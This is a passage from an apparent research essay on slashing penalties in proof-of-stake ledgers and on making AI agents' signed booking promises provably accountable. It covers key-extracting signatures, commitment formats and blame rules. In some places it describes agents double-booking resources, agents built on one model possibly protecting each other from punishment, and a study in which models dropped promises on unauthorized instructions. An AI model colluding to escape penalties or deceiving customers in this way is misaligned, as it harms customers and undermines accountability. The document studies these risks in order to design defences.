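The timing assumption seems harder to satisfy on Ethereum. In the model, all members withdraw together at the end of a fixed period and keep their voting power until then. Ethereum's exit queue releases 57,600 ETH a day, so two thirds of all stake would take about 396 days to leave. The coalition would have to publicly suppress the evidence on both branches for that whole time, while its voting power shrank. Once half the members had left, the rest would have no more stake than the honest validators and could no longer outvote blocks that contained the evidence. Members at the back of the queue would therefore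 risk losing everything, and reluctance to go last could stop the coalition from forming.

The rate limit therefore defends against this attack better than a large stake does, but a coalition with 90% of the stake could still let most of its members exit before losing its majority.

These assumptions also explain why Kannan and Deb reached the opposite conclusion in a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*. In their model without slashing, a briber can promise validators slightly more than their usual reward if an attack fails and a tiny sum if it succeeds, so a successful attack costs the briber almost nothing. With slashing, the briber must also cover the stake the validators lose. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) uses the same reasoning. In both analyses, the bribed validators cannot keep the evidence out of the "canonical fork", the branch that everyone ends up accepting.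 That is plausible when they hold just over a third of the stake, but when they hold two thirds it is true only if somebody else decides which branch counts.

### Punishment by people

Chung and Liu-Zhang limit their result to algorithmic slashing, in which software imposes a penalty based on evidence, without anyone's approval. Social slashing depends on an authority outside the protocol, such as a court, a vote of coin holders, or a community that moves to a new version of the ledger. They suggest that social slashing may be the only effective remedy after an attack like the one they describe.

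According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, the mildest response to a captured chain would be to expel the attackers' validators but let the attackers keep their money. They could rejoin only through an entry queue, which admits stake so slowly that doubling the total would take about 200 days. The community could also destroy some or all of the attackers' stake. Honest validators would build on a branch that started before the attack, and exchanges and other businesses would have to switch to it. Coins on the abandoned branch would then be worth little, even if the attackers had formally withdrawn them.

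Such a rescue would also cause damage. It might cancel payments for goods already delivered, and some users would oppose it because they had profited from the attackers' branch or because they object to overriding the software at all. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pushes for Ethereum to respond to 51% attacks* reports his proposal to reduce improvisation by preparing a more automatic response to censorship by a majority, in which honest validators might move to a new branch.

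Kannan and Deb argue that a credible threat of social slashing can deter validators as well as algorithmic slashing does. They consider social slashing more reliable for double-signing than for censorship. Anyone who joins the network years later can still check two conflicting signatures and confirm that the community punished the right validators. If the community punished validators for censorship, a newcomer would have to take other people's word that they were guilty.

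Validators can act quickly when the offender is an outsider, as those on the Cosmos Hub did in September 2026. According to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, someone spent $20,200 on the voting coins of Neutron, a related blockchain that its developers had stopped expanding, and gained enough votes to take over two applications that held $9.5 million. The Hub's validators halted their own chain and moved about 1.73 million ATOM from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by several validator companies. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, estimates that the attacker kept about a fifth of the money.

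The attacker had not double-signed, so no slashing rule applied. The validators took the money because enough of them agreed to. Social enforcement therefore looks more practical than its critics suggest, at least on a network with few enough validators to coordinate in a day. But the same companies could also take coins from someone who had done nothing wrong. The episode is weaker evidence that social enforcement would work against an attack by the validators themselves, since the people who organized the rescue would then have been the offenders.

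### Agents whose stake is on someone else's ledger

An AI agent that locks up stake on an independent ledger has no vote on its own punishment. *Too Late to Slash* compares algorithmic slashing with an ordinary secured loan, where the borrower cannot stop the bank from seizing the collateral. The agent is in the borrower's position. If a haulier's agent promised one truck to two customers and had $10,000 staked on Ethereum, it could suppress the evidence only with the help of validators who held more than half of the network's stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang put the total stake at roughly $100 billion, and a coalition holding more than half of it would not form to save an agent $10,000.

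Kannan and Deb describe the closest existing arrangement, EigenLayer, which lets people who have staked ETH pledge it a second time as security for other services. If a participant in one of those services provably cheats, Ethereum can take the pledged coins. They point out that this works even if a single participant holds all the stake in the service, because that participant doesn't control Ethereum. Ethereum's software has to be able to check the evidence, and it could check two signed messages against a simple conflict rule.

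Penalizing agents also avoids the hardest part of the recovery that Budish and colleagues designed. When validators equivocate, they may split the ledger that records their stake, and the honest ones must first agree on which version is right. An agent that promises the same truck twice doesn't split the ledger, so the penalty is an ordinary entry in it.

Delay is a worse problem for agents, however. In the proof with three groups, Y escapes punishment because X and Z cannot compare what Y told them. An agent's two customers are in the same position even if the network works perfectly. Honest validators try to reconnect after a fault, but the customers may never have a reason to talk, so there may be no limit on the delay between them. The theorem does not formally cover agents, but an agent can escape in the same way even if all the validators running the ledger are honest.

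### When agents can block their own punishment

The objection in *Too Late to Slash* applies again if the agents run the ledger themselves. Suppose seven haulage firms set up a shared log of promises, each firm's agent runs one of the log's seven servers, and five servers must approve every entry. Any three agents could block evidence, and any five could write whatever they liked. A rule that bars the accused from voting would deal with one offender but not with a group that protects its members in turn. Such a group would be much easier to assemble than two thirds of Ethereum's validators, because the members know each other and each can expect to need the same favour later. Agents built on the same language model might protect each other without arranging it, if each could predict how the others would respond.

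The firms could keep their log but put the stake on a larger ledger that none of them controls. Customers could then use the log to find contradictions, and the agents that run it could not stop a customer from submitting two contradictory signed promises to the larger ledger. Those agents could still hide entries, so each customer should also keep a copy of the signed promises it receives.

A single company that runs the ledger creates a similar problem, since it can reject evidence on its own. An agent that faces the loss of $10,000 should be willing to pay the company up to that amount to reject the evidence. Even without a bribe, a marketplace that earns fees from a busy agent may prefer not to punish it. The company will enforce the rule only if its reputation, its legal liability or a stake of its own makes enforcement worth more to it than the bribe or the fees.

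An attacker can also buy control of a small ledger. The attacker on Neutron paid about $1 for every $470 held in the applications that the vote put under the attacker's control. Agents and their customers should therefore compare the stake on a ledger with both the cost of taking over the ledger and what a dishonest agent could gain.

An outside record can help prove that a ledger keeper ignored evidence. Kannan and Deb write that no algorithm can establish censorship, but *Babylon* (2022), a design that uses Bitcoin's miners to protect proof-of-stake networks, describes a way to do so. If validators ignore a transaction, its sender posts a complaint with a fingerprint of the transaction to a separate chain that the miners maintain. Validators who see the complaint must include the transaction if it is valid. If a block leaves it out and the separate chain shows that the block came after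 the complaint, the network can slash the validators responsible.

A customer with evidence against an agent could use the same method. The customer would post a fingerprint of the two signed promises on a second ledger, and the company running the first ledger would have to process the evidence by a deadline or lose its own stake. That stake would have to be held where the company could not block its seizure. The design still needs an independent enforcer, but it moves that role to a ledger that is harder to corrupt, which customers would need only when the company failed to process their evidence.

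A ledger keeper can protect an agent by delaying the evidence until the agent has withdrawn its stake, which has the same effect as refusing the evidence but looks more innocent. To prevent this, the rules could stop the withdrawal clock when a customer posts a complaint on the outside ledger, instead of when the keeper accepts the evidence. Customers would then need to put down a deposit with each complaint. Otherwise, a competitor could freeze an honest agent's stake by posting a meaningless fingerprint.

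If all of these safeguards fail, an agent's customers probably cannot count on the blockchain's community to rescue them. Buterin has warned, Blockworks reports, that projects which reuse staked ETH should not expect Ethereum's community to split the chain to solve their problems. A community that would hesitate to split the chain for a large financial application won't split it over a double-booked truck. Courts are a more realistic fallback when the agent has an identifiable operator and the loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit. For smaller losses, a penalty that no ledger keeper has to approve would help. Some signature schemes provide one by exposing the signer's secret key when it signs two conflicting messages.

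## Signatures that expose the signer's secret key when used twice

Cryptographers have designed signatures that expose a signer's secret key if the signer contradicts itself. Each signature is for a slot, a position that the signer may fill only once, and anyone who holds two contradictory signatures for the same slot can calculate the key. If that key controls a deposit, the contradiction puts the deposit at risk without a ledger having to accept evidence of it.

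### Coins that name whoever spends them twice

The idea comes from electronic cash. A digital coin is a string of numbers, so its owner can copy it and pay two shops with the same coin. Shops could catch this by calling the bank before every sale, but that would be expensive. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes a design, first presented in 1988, for a coin that shops can accept without calling the bank. The buyer stays anonymous unless they spend the coin twice.

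Each coin contains many hidden copies of the buyer's account number, and the buyer splits every copy into two halves. The first half is a random string of bits. The second is the account number with a bit flipped wherever the random string has a 1. If the account number is 0110 and the random string is 1011, the second half is 1101. Either half alone looks random, but the two together reveal the account number.

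When the buyer pays, the shop picks one half of each pair at random, and the buyer reveals it. If the buyer spends the same coin at a second shop, that shop makes its own random picks. If the two shops' picks differ on even one pair, the bank receives both halves of that pair when the shops deposit the coin, and it can work out the buyer's account number. With 20 pairs, two shops would make identical picks about once in a million times.

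The bank also has to make sure that the coin contains the right account number, without seeing enough of the coin to recognize it later. It therefore asks the buyer to prepare twice as many pairs as the coin needs, opens a random half of them, and signs the rest without seeing their contents.

Chaum and his coauthors found two ways to abuse the basic scheme. First, a buyer could describe the first purchase to a friendly second shop, which would submit the same answers as the first. The bank would know that one of the shops was lying but not which, and it would learn nothing about the buyer. Giving each shop its own fixed pattern of picks prevents this. Second, the bank could frame a customer by inventing a second purchase, because it already knows the account number. To prevent this, the buyer adds secret random numbers to the coin and signs fingerprints of them. The bank can then prove double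 spending only by producing more of those numbers than it saw when it checked the coin.

Exposure is the only penalty in this scheme. The bank still has to recover the money from its customer, in court if necessary, so the threat works only against people the bank can find.

### From a name to a key

Poettering and Stebila (2015), in *Double-authentication-preventing signatures*, proposed a scheme that exposes the signer's secret key if the signer signs two different messages for the same subject. They intended it for certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for which public key belongs to which website. The subject could be a website's name and a year, and the message the site's public key. A second certificate for the same site could let someone impersonate it, and governments might order an authority to issue one. Under this scheme, anyone who saw both certificates could recover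 the authority's secret key and issue certificates in its name. The authority could cite that risk when arguing against the order.

Poettering and Stebila acknowledge that even an accidental double signature exposes the key, so an honest signer may have to keep a list of every subject it has signed. They also describe how a dishonest signer could avoid exposure. If the subject includes exact dates, an authority can issue one certificate valid from 1 May and another valid from 2 May. The subjects differ, so the key stays secret even though the certificates overlap for almost a year. Using calendar years instead of exact dates would prevent this. However, the scheme does not stop a second authority from certifying the same site. Similarly, a haulier could run two agents with separate keys and have each promise the same truck.

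Exposing its secret key would ruin a certificate authority, because browsers and their users rely on that key. An agent that can create a new key for free would lose much less. *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, 2015) adds a financial penalty. It introduces accountable assertions, which a sender attaches to its statements and which expose the sender's Bitcoin key if it makes two different statements in the same context. Before anyone relies on those statements, the sender puts bitcoin in a deposit that the same key controls.

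One of their examples is a bus company whose buses are offline during the day and compare records at night. A passenger locks up a deposit that covers prepaid credit plus a penalty. After each ride, the bus gives the passenger a signed balance with a serial number. To pay for the next ride, the passenger shows the latest balance and makes an accountable assertion about a new random ticket number, with the balance's serial number as the context. A passenger who shows an old balance to a second bus has to make assertions about two ticket numbers in the same context. That night, the company extracts the passenger's secret key from the two assertions, takes the whole deposit, and blacklists the passenger.

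The cheat therefore works for at most a day, and the penalty can be modest, such as the price of a day ticket. But the example depends on one company owning all the buses and collecting their records every night. Customers of a haulier's agent don't routinely bring their records together in this way.

### How two signatures reveal the key

Accountable assertions were large, at about 4 kilobytes each. In *Bitcoin Staking*, Dong, Tse and colleagues (2024) get the same effect from ordinary Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin already accepts, and call the result extractable one-time signatures.

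The calculations keep only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number, q. The signer has a secret key x and picks a secret number k for the signature. From k, the signer computes a public value r, which nobody can feasibly turn back into k. A hash function then combines r and the message into a number e, so a different message gives a different e. The signature consists of r and

s = k + e·x mod q

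Anyone can compute e, but a single signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and x. If the signer uses the same k for a second message, there are two equations:

s1 = k + e1·x mod q

s2 = k + e2·x mod q

Subtracting the second from the first removes k and leaves s1 − s2 = (e1 − e2)·x. The secret key is therefore

x = (s1 − s2)/(e1 − e2) mod q

For example, suppose q = 23, x = 7 and k = 5, and the two messages give e1 = 3 and e2 = 9.

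1. The first signature has s1 = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 3.
2. The second has s2 = 5 + 9·7 = 68, which leaves a remainder of 22.
3. An observer computes s1 − s2 = −19, which is the same as 4 when only remainders count, and e1 − e2 = −6, which is the same as 17.
4. Dividing 4 by 17 means finding the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 17. Since 17·7 = 119 = 5·23 + 4, that number is 7, the secret key.

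In practice q has about 77 digits, which rules out guessing x or k, but the observer's calculation is just as short. Signing the same message twice gives the same s and reveals nothing new, so the signer can safely resend a message.

Signers normally avoid this danger by choosing a new k for every signature, and a cheat would do the same. Dong and colleagues therefore make each validator fix one k per block height in advance and publish a fingerprint of the matching r. Everyone rejects a signature whose r doesn't match. The validators publish these fingerprints on Bitcoin so everybody sees the same list, because a validator with two lists could sign twice without reusing k. The Babylon network uses these signatures. Zellic's *Finality provider*, part of a security audit of Babylon, lists one published value per height among the properties the software must guarantee.

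A haulier's agent could likewise publish one fingerprint for each truck and day, and customers would check the signed promises they receive against the list. Competitors would learn which trucks and days the firm offers, but not who booked them. But someone still has to collect both signatures, so the method doesn't help watchers find contradictions.

### Babylon's penalty for staked bitcoin

Babylon, a proof-of-stake network launched in April 2025, lets people stake bitcoin that never leaves the Bitcoin ledger. Bitcoin's simple scripts cannot evaluate evidence of a double vote on another network, but they can check whether a payment has the right signatures. A double vote exposes the signer's secret key, which can then be used to produce a signature that Bitcoin can check.

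The exposed key alone should not let a thief or the offender collect the stake. In the design by Dong and colleagues, a committee signs a slashing transaction in advance, which sends the stake to an address nobody can spend from. Only the validator's signature is missing, and anyone who has extracted the key can supply it. The committee has to sign because Bitcoin's scripts cannot yet restrict where coins go. Dishonest committee members could help a validator withdraw its stake early, but they could not slash an honest validator because they lack its key. If every member has to sign, one honest member is enough to prevent an early withdrawal. The version that Dong and colleagues tested required only six of nine signatures, so it needed at least four honest members.

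On Babylon, most people delegate their bitcoin to a "finality provider", which signs blocks for them. According to Zellic's *Transaction generation and signing*, both the bitcoin holder and the committee sign the slashing transaction before the stake counts. The committee encrypts its signatures so that the provider's key, once exposed, decrypts those on the slashing transactions of all the provider's delegators. A provider therefore can't get one delegator slashed and spare the rest.

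Key extraction works only on two conflicting messages for the same slot. It cannot punish Ethereum's surround votes, which have different target epochs, or the amnesia attacks that the Cosmos voting rules miss. Dong and colleagues solve this by adding a signing round. After the network's usual vote on a block, each validator signs the result once for that height, using its fixed k. A block becomes final only when validators with more than two thirds of the stake have signed in this round. Validators with more than a third of the stake must therefore sign twice at one height to make two conflicting blocks final, regardless of the method of attack.

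Because the stake is held on Bitcoin, a dishonest majority on Babylon cannot suppress the penalty by controlling Babylon's blocks. Dong and colleagues prove that at least a third of the validators lose their stake after a conflict, even if every validator is dishonest, provided that Bitcoin is secure and the committee has an honest member. Budish and colleagues showed that a network that holds its own stake can't guarantee this against attackers who control two thirds of the stake.

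In April 2026 Babylon had more than 58,000 BTC at stake, worth about $4 billion, and paid stakers only 0.05% a year. EconoTimes' *Babylon's Active Bitcoin (BTC) Stake Falls to 5,401* (2026) reports that the stake fell from 41,605 BTC on 25 November to 5,401 BTC by early December. On 17 November Fisher Yu, one of Babylon's founders, had proposed ending bitcoin staking by the end of the year. CoinLab's *Babylon co-founder proposes ending Bitcoin staking in 2026* (2026) reports that Yu wants to move engineers and security staff to a system for borrowing against bitcoin, which is a commercial reason and doesn't suggest that the signatures failed.

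### Whether agents should use them

Key extraction would suit an agent that may sign only one promise per slot. If it signed two different promises for the same slot, the customers who received them could compare them and calculate the agent's secret key, and no platform could overrule the result. Whoever keeps the ledger could still block the payment from the deposit, but the key would be public, which would hurt an agent that had built up a reputation under it.

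The agent's operator has the key from the start and could withdraw an unlocked deposit just before signing the second promise. Ruffing and colleagues therefore lock the deposit until a fixed date, and recipients ignore statements made after that date. Like a withdrawal delay, the lock has to last longer than the agent's promises.

The penalty also depends on who can take the deposit once the key is exposed. If the key alone is enough, the operator, who also has it, can compete for the deposit when the lock expires. On Bitcoin, the design by Ruffing and colleagues leaves such a deposit to whichever miner claims it first, and the cheat might be a miner too. A cheat with a quarter of all mining power would win back the deposit a third of the time, so the deposit would have to be one and a half times the intended penalty.

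Naming a beneficiary avoids the race, because until the lock expires, a payment from the deposit needs both the agent's key and the beneficiary's. However, a haulier could name a sister company and lose nothing, much like the buyer with a friendly shop in the electronic cash scheme. A customer would be a more trustworthy choice, but when an agent promises one truck to two customers, only one of them can be the beneficiary. Babylon destroys the stake, so no accomplice can collect it, but this leaves no money to reward the person who finds the conflict.

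Accidents would be more expensive than under ordinary slashing. If an operator ran two copies of an agent with the same key and the same list of k values, the key would be exposed as soon as the copies signed different promises for one slot. An Ethereum validator loses about 0.2% of its stake for such an accident, but whoever extracts an agent's key might be able to take the whole deposit and anything else the key controls. Dong and colleagues therefore advise validators to use a separate key for staking. A named beneficiary could forgive an honest mistake by leaving the deposit alone, but the key would remain exposed.

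Exposing the key also weakens the evidence for the agent's other promises. In the example above, anyone who knows that x = 7 can take the first signature and compute k = 3 − 3·7 = −18, which is the same as 5. With x and k, they can sign any other message for that slot. The same calculation works for every slot in which the agent has published or handed over a signature. After the agent contradicts itself once, a stranger could forge contradictions for all its honest bookings, and a customer with a genuine promise could no longer prove that the agent had signed it. Customers would need proof that their promises existed before the exposure, such as a fingerprint on a public ledger. Ordinary slashing avoids this problem because it leaves the key secret.

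The penalty is also hard to match to the severity of the offense, because two signatures reveal either the whole key or nothing. Poettering and Stebila sketch a partial remedy: double-signing would expose only half of a second key, which would weaken the signer's security enough to force a change of key but leave some time to make it. They warn that the combination needs a thorough security analysis. On Babylon, the slashing transaction takes a preset portion of the stake, according to Spark's online explainer *bitcoin staking*. An agent's operator could similarly use one key with a small deposit for single trucks and another with a large deposit for whole fleets. But the amount cannot depend on later events, such as how much the customers lost or how many agents failed together.

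Ruffing and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that key extraction is unnecessary on a ledger that can run more elaborate programs, because ordinary signatures are enough evidence of double-signing there. An agent with stake on Ethereum would therefore gain little from it. Key extraction makes more sense for deposits on Bitcoin, or for small payments in places with poor connections, such as on buses.

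Conflicting promises expose the signer's key only if they fall into the same slot. An agent that promised a truck from 9:00 to 12:00 and again from 11:00 to 15:00 would not expose its key if each time range counted as a separate slot. Dong and colleagues mention a newer type of signature that exposes the key under more general conflict rules, but its keys don't work with Bitcoin. With the simpler type, the agent would have to sign separately for every hour of each booking, so that both promises included a signature for 11:00 to 12:00.

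## Writing agent commitments so that a contradiction can be proved

The protocol assigns a slot to each validator's vote, but an agent's promise has no slot until somebody designs a format that includes one. Suppose an AI agent handles bookings for a company that rents out servers with graphics processors (GPUs). On 1 March 2027 the agent promises a genetics lab sole use of server gpu-17 from 14:00 to 15:00 on 4 March. Ten minutes later it promises the same hour to a film studio. A person who read both emails would see the contradiction at once, but the ledger that holds the agent's stake needs something it can check by rule. A commitment record, which is a signed promise written in fixed fields, serves this purpose.

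### Two records for one hour

The table shows what each buyer would hold. The short codes stand for much longer keys, fingerprints and signatures.

| Field | Lab's record | Studio's record |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | GPU hours, version 1 | GPU hours, version 1 |
| Signer | key 9c41 | key 9c41 |
| Subject | server gpu-17 | server gpu-17 |
| Slot | 4 March 2027, 14:00 UTC, booking 1 | 4 March 2027, 14:00 UTC, booking 1 |
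| Value | sole use by key 5e07 (the lab) | sole use by key b2d8 (the studio) |
| Terms | contract with fingerprint 3a90 | contract with fingerprint c716 |
| Signed at | 1 March, 09:00 | 1 March, 09:10 |
| Expiry | 4 March, 15:00 | 4 March, 15:00 |
| Signature | 71fa | 0be3 |

The subject and slot together serve the same purpose as a validator's target epoch. The agent may sign only one record for booking 1 of that hour on that server. The buyer has to go in the value field. If the buyer were part of the slot, every buyer would have a separate slot, and the agent could sell the same hour to any number of people without signing conflicting records. The booking number stays at 1 unless someone cancels or changes the booking.

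The rulebook field keeps a message written for one purpose from counting as another. An agent may quote ten customers a price for the same hour, and those quotes must not count as bookings. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a design for budgets that agents pass to each other, takes the same precaution, so that nobody can reinterpret the identifier of an operation as that of a transfer or a receipt. The expiry shows the buyer when the promise ends and sets the minimum time that the ledger must keep the stake locked.

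A signature covers an exact string of characters, so all programs must write the same record in the same way. For this reason, Mih (2026) plans to require a fixed format in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, a draft standard for signed exchanges between companies' agents. Writing prices in whole cents also helps, because the same price could otherwise appear as 3.4 or 3.40. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) write all amounts this way in *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study of agents that book hotel rooms.

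The contract can be ordinary prose, because the record contains only its fingerprint and no rule has to interpret it. But a promise that exists only as prose gets no protection. An email offering "some GPU time on Thursday afternoon" has no slot, so an agent could send it to fifty customers without risking its stake. Customers who want protection have to refuse to pay until they receive a record.

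### Checking the evidence

Two validly signed records conflict if they have the same rulebook, signer, subject and slot but differ in any other field. The signature itself does not count as a field, because some signature schemes can produce several valid signatures for one text. Anyone who holds both records can send them to the ledger, which then does the following:

1. It looks up the stake locked under key 9c41.
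2. It checks both signatures with that key.
3. It confirms that the rulebook, subject and slot match.
4. It confirms that the records differ. In this case the buyers, contracts and signing times do.
5. It checks that the evidence has arrived in time and that it has not already imposed a penalty for these records.

If every check succeeds, the ledger deducts the penalty from the stake. The checks do not depend on whether gpu-17 exists, which buyer paid, or who eventually used the server.

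Sending the same record again is harmless, as it is with a validator's vote. In the budget design, only a known identifier with new contents counts as equivocation. An agent that loses its connection should therefore resend the stored record, because writing a new one with a later signing time would break the rule even if the buyer were the same. Eberhardt and Habiba avoid this by saving the exact record before sending it and reusing it for every retry.

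The fifth check is harder than it looks. *Too Late to Slash* notes that a network must recognize a violation it has already punished, even if someone submits it again in a different encoding. An agent can also sell the same hour to ten buyers, whose ten records form 45 conflicting pairs. A penalty for every pair would be excessive, but a single penalty would let the agent keep selling the hour after its first conviction without further punishment. The ledger could instead impose one penalty for each record beyond the first, or nine in total.

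### Naming what the agent sells

The rule works only if both records use the same name for the same thing. The agent might sell gpu-17 to the lab and "all of rack 4" to the studio, although gpu-17 is in rack 4. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) gives the general requirement that two claims on resources must share at least one identifier if they can conflict. The agent could publish a list of its servers and sign a separate record for each server in the rack. Buyers would reject any name that is not on the list.

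Identical goods cause a different problem. Suppose the company has eight identical servers and the agent sells "one server" for the same hour nine times. Any two of the nine records are compatible, so no pair proves that the agent has oversold. The company could fix this by numbering the servers from 1 to 8. To oversell, the agent would then have to sell the same number twice for the same hour, which creates a conflict, or sell server 9, which the buyer can see does not exist.

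Some bookings clash even though their times do not overlap. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models manage a simulated camping-equipment rental shop for 200 days. Returned equipment had to go through a cleaning queue and was not ready until the next day at the earliest. Some models repeatedly scheduled equipment without leaving time for cleaning. A conflict rule could include a fixed gap, such as ten minutes to wipe a server, but not a queue whose length depends on other customers.

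### Cancelled and changed bookings

If the lab cancels on 2 March, the agent should be free to sell the hour to the studio. But the lab still has its signed record, and anyone who presented it with the studio's record could claim a contradiction. The conflict rule has to distinguish this resale from a double booking without relying on documents that only one side may have.

The booking number can do this. When the lab cancels, it signs a release that identifies its record. The agent then signs booking 2 for the studio and attaches the lab's record and release. The two bookings do not conflict because their numbers differ. Changing the price for the same buyer would also require a new number and the buyer's signed consent.

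The studio must refuse booking 2 unless the attachments go all the way back to booking 1. Otherwise, the agent could give the lab booking 1, make up a higher number for the studio, and avoid a conflict. Signing a false booking 1 to a sister company and attaching that company's release would not help the agent, because the lab and the studio would then hold two different records for booking 1. Ethereum similarly makes validators state their grounds for a vote in the source field. The drawback of the attachments is that the studio learns about the lab's cancelled booking.

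A deadline is a weaker basis for a new booking than a release. The agent might hold the hour for the lab until noon, then sell it to the studio if the lab has not confirmed. The expiry time in the lab's record would show that the hold had ended, but the studio would have to check the time itself because the agent writes the signing time. *When AI Agents Commit* requires proof of release before an earlier grant can be replaced and does not accept a timeout instead. In Eberhardt and Habiba's design, a buyer keeps its money reserved past the seller's deadline until it sees a signed closing record, because a confirmation may still be on its way.

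Requiring a signed release also protects the agent from wrongly dropping a promise when an unauthorized person tells it to, which language models often do. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed six models in a simulated company chat, where each promised an employee to do something and later read a message cancelling the request. Only that employee, or someone authorized by the employee or company policy, was entitled to cancel. When there was no written policy and an unauthorized colleague told the model to drop the promise, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%. A rental agent could similarly take a remark from someone else at the lab as a cancellation, sell the hour again and lose its stake.

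Models did better when they had both a written policy and a ledger of their commitments. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both. An operator could also put the check outside the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate called the Airlock, which carries out an agent's action only if the agent supplies a correct proof that the action is allowed. A similar gate in front of the signing key could refuse to sign booking 2 without the lab's release. This would prevent accidental contradictions, but a dishonest operator could remove the gate.

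### A comparable design for supply chains

The closest worked-out design is still *ECO/CPO-DAG*, the supply-chain scheme from the first section, which Sebastian Cochinescu of the University of Bucharest published in July 2026. Each claim has a subject, such as a batch of vaccine, but no exclusive slot, so a company can sign many claims about one batch. Software tests pairs of these claims against rules about the physical world.

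Each claim contains an identifier, the subject, a time, references to earlier claims, the sealed contents and a signature. To seal the contents, the company publishes a value computed from them and a random number. Nobody can learn the contents from this value, and the company cannot later produce different contents that match it. The identifier is a hash of the company's public key and all the other fields except the signature. The signature covers the identifier, so changing any of those fields invalidates it.

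The references link the claims into a graph that shows which claims came first. Participants don't vote on the graph, and each keeps its own copy of the claims it has received. Observers look up claims by subject, so a company can't hide a claim by leaving out a reference to it.

Anyone who finds two claims that break a rule can compile a contradiction proof. It contains both claims, the type of rule they break, the challenger's identity, a deposit, and a demonstration that the rule applies. The demonstration can be the opened contents of the claims or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the claims conflict without revealing them. The challenger loses the deposit if the proof fails the check, and receives a share of the penalty if the proof leads to one.

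The rules fall into five classes:

| Class | What the two claims assert | When the penalty is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One subject was in two places at the same time | One company signed both |
| Temporal | Events happened at times that contradict their known order | One company signed both |
| Quantity | More came out of a process than went in | One company signed both |
| Quality | The goods were in incompatible conditions | One company signed both, and no later treatment could explain the difference |
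| Regulatory | The goods complied under a certificate that had been revoked or had expired | One company signed both the compliance claim and the revocation or expiry record |

A double-booked GPU is most like the spatial class, since one server cannot give two buyers sole use at the same time. Unlike a supply-chain claim, which describes something that has already happened, a booking is about the future, so two bookings can conflict before either buyer has suffered a loss.

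### Who gets the blame

To decide whom to penalize, Cochinescu defines a blame function, which takes the two claims and the rule they break and returns either a company's name or "ambiguous". It works as follows:

1. If one company signed both claims and they cannot both be true, it blames that company.
2. If one company's own figures break the quantity rule, it blames that company. A factory might report taking in 100 kg of an ingredient and sending out 120 kg. Either figure could be true, but the factory can't have produced 20 kg from nothing.
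3. In every other case it returns "ambiguous". The ledger takes no stake, and people have to settle the dispute.

Cochinescu rejects having software blame whoever signed last when two parties' claims conflict. If a shipper claims to have sent 90 kg and the receiver claims to have received 100 kg, that rule would punish an honest receiver for the shipper's understatement.

Even two conflicting claims from one company may not prove a contradiction. A supplier might describe a batch as damaged on Monday and sound on Wednesday because it made an authorized repair on Tuesday. An observer who has not seen the repair record would suspect a lie, and could rule out a repair only by knowing that no such record exists anywhere. People therefore decide this case instead of the blame function. The earlier example of the refrigeration certificate is different because nothing done later could reconcile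 the certificate with the company's own log.

Without booking numbers, a double-booked server would be as ambiguous as the repaired batch, because an unseen cancellation might explain it. The attached release allows an automatic penalty by putting the explanation in the second record. Other disputes about the server would remain ambiguous. If agents from two companies each sold the same hour on gpu-17, one might be an authorized reseller. If the lab said the server was down and the agent said it was running, the signatures would not show which was right.

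Cochinescu proves in the no-false-accusation theorem that this blame function does not punish an honest company, except with negligible probability. A company is honest here if it never signs two claims that cannot both be true and its own figures always balance. A penalty is possible in only two cases. In the first, two incompatible claims carry the company's valid signatures. An honest company never signs such a pair, so someone would have had to forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash, and neither is feasible. In the second, the company's own figures break the quantity rule, which the theorem's conditions exclude. The function labels every other contradiction "ambiguous" and imposes no penalty.

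The theorem is easy to prove because the blame function leaves out every doubtful case. Cochinescu thinks this omission may limit the design in practice more than its inability to catch consistent liars. If a contradiction is ambiguous, a customer could still take the two signed claims to an arbitrator or a court. The theorem does not cover stolen keys, since a thief's signatures are valid.

### The chance that someone notices

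A contradiction leads to a penalty only if someone finds both halves of it. Suppose h honest observers look for a particular contradiction, and each has a probability of at least p of finding it. If their searches are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is at most (1 − p)^h. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore at least

1 − (1 − p)^h

With p = 0.5, three observers find the contradiction at least 87.5% of the time. The formula also has a version for continuous monitoring. If each observer would find it at an average rate of 0.05 per hour, three observers have a 97% chance of finding the contradiction within a day.

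The assumption of independence matters because observers who have the same claims and run the same checks will all find a contradiction or all miss it, so adding more of them doesn't help. Cochinescu has each observer check a different random sample of claim pairs, which makes their results independent and reduces the work. An observer needs both contradictory claims to find the contradiction, so h includes only observers who hold both.

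In the GPU example, the lab has one record and the studio has the other. If neither shows its record to anyone else, h is zero and so is the chance of detection. If each buyer independently publishes its record with a probability of 30%, both records become public only 9% of the time, so the chance of detection cannot exceed 9% no matter how many watchers are paid.

Cochinescu tested the formula with a program that simulated the observers on one machine, using made-up supply-chain data. A single observer found a contradiction in 50.1% of 736 trials. Given that rate, the formula predicts 87.6% for three observers and 99.6% for eight, and the simulated rates were 86.1% and 100%. But the program gave each observer an independent sample, so the test confirms the arithmetic without showing that real observers would be independent.

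The program also tested the blame function. All 280 contradiction proofs it produced were genuine, and 600 honest events produced none. The blame function penalized 52 contradictions by companies and seven breaches of the quantity rule, and left 11 disputes for people to decide. Those proportions depend on the data Cochinescu generated, so they don't indicate how many real disputes software could settle.

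Checking a proof took about a millisecond, but searching for contradictions slowed as a subject's history grew, from 2.7 microseconds with one earlier claim to about 3 milliseconds with a hundred. GPU records would be easier to search, because a watcher could file them by server, hour and booking number and look for a second entry. Watchers would have to keep old records for as long as the stake stayed locked, because proving a contradiction requires both conflicting records.

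### Getting both records into one place

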